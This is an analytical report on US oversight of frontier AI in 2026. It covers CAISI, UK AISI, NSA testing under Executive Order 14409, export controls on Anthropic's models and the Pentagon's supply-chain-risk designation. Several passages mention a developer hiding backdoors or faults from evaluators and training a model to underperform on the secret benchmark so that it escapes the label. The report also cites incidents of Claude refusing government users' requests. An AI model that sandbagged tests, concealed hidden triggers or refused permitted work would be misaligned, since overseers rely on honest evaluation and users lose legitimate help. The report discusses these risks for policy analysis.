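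Readers can learn little from these public reports about how CAISI treats American companies. CAISI could test DeepSeek's model without permission, but it needs a company's permission to test an unreleased American model and may have to protect that company's secrets afterwards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, found that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This is only weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, because the companies choose what to publish and some of CAISI's findings may be secret.

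### CAISI's position in late 2026

CAISI has very little government money for this work. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund added about $5 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI needed more resources, in part because the experts it wants can earn far more in the private sector. CAISI has a few dozen technical staff, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos.

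Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had asked for the halt while they implemented the new executive order. Cairncross, who works in the White House, had pushed for security officials to have more say over the evaluation of models. CAISI kept testing internally, but in November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found that the centre was still not publishing its research.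 However, the public can read how CAISI thinks evaluators should test models, because NIST still has the centre's draft guide to measuring uplift open for comment.

There is a reasonable argument for a temporary halt, since a report that a model is good at finding a particular kind of flaw could help attackers before anyone has fixed that flaw. This would justify delaying or editing some reports on hacking, but it does not explain a general five-month halt that also covers models already on sale and risks unrelated to computer security.

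By then, the centre's staff were also reporting informally to the White House. About six months before October, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, according to CNA. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and money, both of which it has needed. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, but Transformer concluded that the evaluation had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders.

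Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thinks officials are treating AI safety as a security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The Associated Press reported no case of officials changing findings, but outsiders have no way of noticing such changes while the centre publishes nothing.

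A bipartisan bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the Commerce Department's AI testing institute to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon, according to Transformer. They worry that the Commerce Department's main job, promoting economic growth, may conflict with judging whether products are safe. The Energy Department is a serious candidate because it has supercomputers and nuclear expertise. The Pentagon would have a different conflict of interest, because it buys models from the companies the institute tests and wants them quickly.

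### Britain's larger institute

UK AISI has the same basic role as CAISI. Even counting the loan to CAISI, it has almost six times CAISI's funding, according to Transformer, and more than three times the staff.

Like CAISI, UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no regulatory powers, but it seems to have more influence within its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British computer networks and is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. GCHQ's former chief AI officer became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

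These links are with intelligence and cybersecurity bodies rather than the armed forces. They give the institute access to people who know how foreign hackers work, which helps it design realistic tests. They may also draw it closer to an agency with its own interest in hacking tools. But the civilian institute is still the British government's main office for frontier AI, whereas in the United States security officials have taken over part of that role.

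### The American request to withhold models

UK AISI's advantage depends on American companies, which make the models it most needs to test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute first. This was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

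An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from Cairncross's office. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

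The White House wanted to secure American computer systems before sharing the models with its partners. A senior US official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If so, the companies had not always followed it, since UK AISI had regularly tested their models before release.

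The security argument is strongest for a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, because every additional copy gives spies another chance to steal it. Giving a copy to a British government laboratory would probably add little to that risk. The delay would do little harm if American tests were quick, but CAISI has only a few dozen technical staff to evaluate a growing number of models. A long wait could mean that the British results arrive after the release, too late for the developer to fix a problem before the public has the model.

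The request would also remove a second check on the models that worry governments most. Two teams with different tests are more likely to find a weakness than one, and UK AISI had been finding weaknesses that the companies included in their public safety reports. With CAISI's reports suspended, these were among the few government findings on new American models that the public could still read.

Reports of the request did not mention any legal penalty, so the companies could in principle refuse. But according to the Politico report, refusing would risk angering an administration that had already restricted Anthropic's exports that summer. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1, including to international partners, as soon as possible. The British government played down the dispute and said its institute was still working closely with both companies.

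## The National Security Agency as judge of new AI models

The United States has given the NSA the first judgement on a new model's hacking ability, whereas Britain tests frontier AI mainly through a civilian institute. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the agency's director decides whether a model would be dangerous enough in a hacker's hands to need the government's attention before release.

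The order was a response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic held it back and gave a preview to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence, hoping they would repair the flaws before criminals or foreign spies found them. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the argument that followed in the White House. An early draft of the order gave the government 90 days with a new model. Trump rejected it hours before the planned ceremony in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition, welcomed the final 30-day limit because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases".

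In May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department also disagreed about who should do the testing, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order settled most of that dispute in the NSA's favour.

### The text of the order

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The officials are the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks.

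The three must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NIST, but these officials only advise. CAISI is part of NIST, so CAISI's civilian testers may comment on the benchmark but do not control it.

The NSA's director then makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's head and other Pentagon officials. The list for this step omits the Treasury and NIST. The phrase "such a determination" follows wording about setting the threshold, so it might refer only to the threshold. Most commentators think it also covers the decision on each model, and a later clause lets developers ask whether a particular model qualifies.

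A developer whose model qualifies may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these partners, which are outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not specify how long the partners have the model before its public release.

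The order forbids anyone to read section 3 as authorising a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for releasing a model. This protection covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's control of exports. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials began to treat the scheme as a licence.

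The order also covers only hacking, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as saying that developers can decline the program but not the label.

### One model, day by day

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at writing and testing code. The order sets only the 30-day maximum. The other intervals here are invented, and the secret framework may arrange the steps differently.

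On day 1 the company asks the government whether its model is covered and gives the NSA access under confidentiality terms. From day 2 to day 9, NSA staff run 20 secret tasks, such as breaking into a replica of a company's network. The threshold is 10 successes, and the model completes 12 tasks. On day 10 the director consults the other officials and names it a covered frontier model.

The government has access to the model from day 11 to day 40. Its experts use it to look for flaws in federal systems, while the company keeps working on safeguards and agrees with officials on a list of partners. On day 41 a bank, an electricity company and a software maker receive the model and start fixing the flaws it finds. If the company gives them 30 days, the public gets the model on day 71.

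| Who | What they learn | What they may never learn |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The label, and as much of the assessment as officials choose to share | The tasks, the threshold and the reasons for the result |
| The NSA | The score, the model's hacking methods and any flaws it finds | What the company knows from training and does not pass on |
| The partners | What the model can do to their own systems | The score, and why officials chose them over others |
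| The public | What the company announces at release | That the NSA tested the model, how it scored and who had it first |

Sacks was right that 30 days need not delay a release, but only if the company has a month of other work to do. In this example, the company could use the time to improve its safeguards. The partners' month is a further wait, as is any time the NSA needs to decide on the label.

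### A finished framework that nobody may read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not, and that officials would not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A smaller company with a strong model would have to guess at terms that its largest rivals had seen in draft. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in September.

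Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, requested the framework and related records on 7 August and then sued. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials replied on 30 October that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and were withholding all of them. One was a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Among the exemptions the government claimed for it was the one for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or only part of it may be classified.

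In August the White House told major developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This leaves a large gap, because testing before release matters more for these models. A company can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied. However, Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review, and making only American developers wait a month might help their Chinese competitors. That concern probably influenced the decision, since Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) describes a debate in Washington about how to compete with cheap open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The NSA can still test an open-weight model once it is public, but by then it can only warn people about what it finds.

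The NSA's own ambitions are wider. At a conference in August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted "access to all the models" and would take advantage of it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" might mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Customers do all of these things. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had let the agency test an unreleased model.

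VandeHei (2026) gave a fuller account on 6 December in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows them down. He also wrote that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or his sources for this, or explain what legal power officials had used. If he is right, the government has gone well beyond the order's offer of voluntary access.

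Intelligence officials have also gained influence over broader AI policy. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton oversees the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" influenced the choice.

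### Protecting networks and breaking into them

The NSA protects classified American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, which often depends on software flaws that the owners have not repaired. The same programs run on both sets of networks. When a new model finds a weakness in a common router, the agency has a reason to report it, so that American networks can be repaired, and a reason to keep it secret, so that it can break into foreign ones.

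The agency also wants the models for its own work. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the NSA is testing versions of Mythos on the defences of American military networks and measuring how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency therefore has an interest in decisions about release. For example, parts of it briefly lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the government. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

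The NSA would benefit from labelling more models as covered and from keeping each one longer, which could distort its judgement. For 30 days before the partners receive a covered model, the agency could use it to search foreign networks for flaws, while the owners of those networks could not use it to find and repair them. DOT&E faces the opposite pressure, because the officials who want a weapon would like its tests to end sooner.

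The order subjects the government's access to confidentiality and "use" requirements, so the framework might forbid the NSA from using a test copy for spying. That would answer much of the objection, but outsiders can't check this while the text is secret. The order also requires the director to consult CISA, which does no foreign spying, though CISA cannot overrule the decision.

### The request to pause cryptography research

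A dispute over encryption in late 2026 gives some evidence of how the NSA handles the conflict. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government. VandeHei reports that Google made similar disclosures to a lesser extent. The companies have not broken the encryption, he writes, but they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

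*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), citing the New York Times, says the NSA responded by asking the two companies to halt this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The request came weeks before the public knew of the problem.

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that relies on different mathematics. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies supported the call. On the same day the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics'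 *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause in testing. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they defended the testing. They argued that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discovery. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) treated this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. VandeHei wrote a day later that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

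The NSA had a good defensive reason for the request. Officials feared that China might steal the research, and the companies are responsible for their own security. But a codebreaking agency would also want to be the first to hear of a new way to break codes, and its proposed arrangement would have allowed that.

The public warning is evidence against the most cynical explanation, since an agency that cared only about reading foreign messages would be unlikely to tell the world to abandon the encryption it hoped to break. VandeHei adds that the warning came sooner than the companies had expected. But he also writes that the government and the companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, and the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the NSA knew of the weaknesses before it warned the public, or what it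 did in the meantime. The companies also have their own interest in continuing research that has brought them much prestige.

The order gives the NSA no authority over research, so the request did not use the order's powers. As far as anyone has shown, the companies were free to refuse.

### Checking the NSA's work

The other main criticism is that one official both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes. A threshold test can easily produce such mistakes. In the example above, a model that really succeeds at half of such tasks would score below 10 out of 20 about 41% of the time and escape the label by luck. A second team running its own set of tasks would often catch the error.

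Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects to the lack of public reporting. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give GAO a role. Developers without security clearance may not learn their own model's score, and neither will many of the people who protect critical infrastructure. Hickok compares this with drug approvals and car safety, where regulators publish criteria and keep records that courts and outside experts can eventually examine. She also doubts that many foreign governments will trust a certificate from the NSA. The public lost another source of information when CAISI was ordered to stop publishing soon after the executive order, as Senator Budd's office noted in its *CAISI Letter* (2026).

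The case for keeping the benchmark itself secret is sound, and Hickok acknowledges part of it. An enemy with the tasks could work out which attacks the government can detect, and a developer with them could train a model to fail just often enough to avoid the label. But the government could publish how many models it has assessed, how many it has labelled and how long each review took without creating either danger. It is also hard to see why the framework must be kept from the public when three companies have read a draft.

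The NSA's skill is a better argument for its role. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to red-team the best models and deal with an encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland headquarters, where much of the world's most advanced codebreaking is done, while CAISI has a few dozen technical staff. A tester who doesn't know how the best human hackers work can't judge whether a model matches them. That is a strong reason to have the NSA run the tests, but a weaker one to let its director also decide on the label without an outside check, or to give officials a say in which companies get a new model first.

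Concentrating the work also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could become a target for hackers.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a check that would keep the secrets within cleared institutions. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are independent research organisations that do most of their work for a government sponsor. The proposal names four:

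- the National Security Engineering Center, run by MITRE
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University

An assessor, acting as an intermediary between the developer and the agencies, would examine the model against the government's standard, and cleared officials would then make the final decision. FedRAMP, the government's approval process for cloud services, already works roughly this way. The centres have secure buildings, technical staff and existing contracts with the Pentagon. Their agreements limit outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess.

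The outside centres depend on the Pentagon, and one that disagreed with the NSA too often might worry about its next contract, especially since the proposal counts existing ties with the agencies as an advantage. An outside centre would be good at finding errors in the tests, but it would offer less protection against an NSA that wanted a model for itself, unless the centre could also report disagreements to Congress or a civilian agency. Outside review would also take time, and the government's access lasts a month at most.

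Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This part would be easier to adopt because the criteria would describe what partners do and reveal nothing about the benchmark. A hospital software company that wants early access currently cannot find out whether it qualifies.

Checking a model before release would not be enough alone, because developers can give it new abilities afterwards through further training. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any threshold, published or classified, should serve only as a first screen. The government would also need to detect these later changes, collect incident reports and update its criteria as the technology changes.

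### Whether this is licensing in practice

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before releasing a product and penalises those that don't. The order does neither. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute authorising it, and that the courts would have quickly stopped him if he had tried.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and access to them by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. S&P Global (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably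 separate foreign from American users.

The government partly reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a 26 June letter that restored listed organisations' access to Mythos 5. The letter noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases.

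OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the same day but, at the government's request, gave them only to a small group of partners. The company did not think such government access should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to a licence, though none does alone. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to agree. The Center is a progressive group that opposes Trump on most matters, but people on the right have reached the same view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argues that the order in fact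 established an involuntary approval system and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it.

The most direct support came from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway, according to S&P Global. He was attaching a penalty to a scheme that the president described as voluntary.

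Some features of a licensing system are still missing, including published conditions, an application process and a clear way to appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" that works through interventions in individual cases. Its legal basis is also uncertain. The Harvard Law Review finds export law an awkward fit for a model that customers use over the internet, partly because the Trump administration itself withdrew the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. A company might well win a lawsuit, but while it waited it would have to keep its product off the market or risk breaking the law.

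The claim that the programme is licensing in practice is therefore largely right for the most capable models of the leading American companies, which have a great deal to lose by refusing. It does not hold for open-weight models, which the programme excludes. There is little evidence about developers outside the leading group. Conner (2026) stresses in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers.

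The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it objects to a power with no published limits. Under such a power, officials could, for example, secretly give one political party's committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's. The Center wants Congress to provide a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic took a similar position on the day it lost its models, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

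### What lay behind the June withdrawal

No public evidence shows that a finding by the NSA or any other defence agency caused the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The order's benchmark was not due until 1 August, seven weeks after Lutnick's letter. Kessler told Congress that the decision had not gone through interagency review, and that such a letter does not need formal approval from the Defense Department, although the department helps review ordinary export licences.

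Kessler attributed the decision to "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and pointed to CAISI. He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House beforehand, but he denied that the decision was based on a phone call.

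The stated reason did concern defence. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), Lutnick's letter, which Reuters obtained, warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The NSA may have supplied that warning informally, since it follows foreign military intelligence and was already using Mythos. But a civilian ministry could have reached the same conclusion by reading Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do.

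The Center for American Progress suggests that the Pentagon's legal and political fight with Anthropic, which began in February, may have been another motive for the export controls. It thinks the administration deserves little benefit of the doubt because of this fight, but the Center does not show that the Pentagon asked for the controls.

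## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as a negotiation over contract terms. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that buying from it endangers national security. The designation limits the use of Anthropic's products in defence work, including work by other contractors. It made the Pentagon something close to a regulator of a company it had bought from, and the Pentagon justified it as an assessment of risk.

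### From two limits to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon later received its own versions, called Claude Gov, on looser terms than the public gets. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

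The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the CDAO awarded the company a contract in July 2025.

That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the CDAO. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move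 to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier could have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. He also raised the possibility of treating the company as essential and using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

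Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

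Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### The two laws behind the label

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it feared that suppliers could introduce counterfeit or malicious code into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer statute is section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 act that gives similar powers to the heads of federal agencies. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained how section 4713 works in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*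 (2026).

| | Section 3252 and its regulations | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Steps beforehand | Consultation, a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the company and a chance to reply, which the secretary may delay if the need is urgent |
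| What the Pentagon may bar | The company's products in national security systems | Contracts with the company, and subcontracts that use it for the Pentagon's work |
| Route to court | A lawsuit in a federal district court | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice |

Neither law lets the Pentagon ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. A shipbuilder could have to keep Claude out of a navy contract but could still use it to write advertisements for its civilian ships. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth's wider ban had no basis in statute. Contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

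### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order and both of Hegseth's actions on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

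On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the designation violated section 3252, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She made her order against enforcing the designation permanent.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 act depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority reasoned that training a model to refuse certain tasks amounts to "manipulating" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also treated the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice as harmless. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the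 2018 act, like the older law, required malicious intent.

Both rulings can stand because the two statutes differ, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while the majority found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that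 the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The outcome was still open in late November.

### A four-page risk assessment

Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday. The following Monday, 2 March, Michael produced a four-page memo that contained the government's entire rationale. Under Pentagon regulations, the under secretary for intelligence makes such assessments, but Michael said a reorganisation had moved such work on AI to his office. He was also negotiating with Anthropic, so he was assessing a company with which he was in dispute. The rules that separate DOT&E from weapons developers exist to prevent this kind of conflict of interest.

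The court record allows a comparison between the memo's main claims and the tests that could have checked them.

| Michael's claim | What the record showed | A test that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government dropped this claim | Trying to reach a deployed copy from outside |
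| Claude could "drift" as Anthropic adds data | A deployed model does not change, and a new one has to replace it | Running the same tasks on successive versions |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before use, and the government did not claim that its audit had found tampering | Searching for hidden triggers in Claude and its rivals |
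| Anthropic wanted a say in operations | By Michael's account, it had said that the Pentagon would have to call it to request an exception to a limit | None, because this is a contract dispute |

A technical evaluation would have identified a way the system could fail, tried to produce that failure and reported how often it happened. Michael's memo contained no test results and did not compare Anthropic with other suppliers. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. The official papers state that no less intrusive measure was available but do not discuss any alternatives.

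One of Michael's concerns is technically sound. A developer could, in theory, hide a fault in a future model, and the Pentagon's tests would probably miss it because they use prompts that imitate real use. But the developers of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok could do the same, and the Pentagon decides when any new version enters service. The concern is a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly.

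The D.C. Circuit's majority focused on another risk, that Claude's training might make it refuse a task the Pentagon considered authorised. Evaluators can measure how often a model refuses such tasks, but the memo included no refusal rate, and the majority relied on two kinds of incident.

The first was that Claude had refused requests from government users. In the case Lin described, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The second was a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which the majority said left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a comment to a software vendor. Amodei had then told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

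The majority found "ample support" for the exclusion, but it asked whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, not whether the memo was technically sound. It resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was involved, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). At the hearing in May, two judges described the model in terms that would fit any large language model: Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", and Katsas stressed that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

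Lin thought the stated reasons were a pretext, noting that they had changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael warned in a declaration that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. She also pointed out that two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he had written in an email that a deal was close.

The memo is best understood as a judgement about whether the Pentagon could trust a supplier. Defence ministries have to make such judgements, sometimes without waiting for laboratory tests. But the Pentagon learned almost nothing new about Claude's behaviour from this one.

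### Dependence on a supplier

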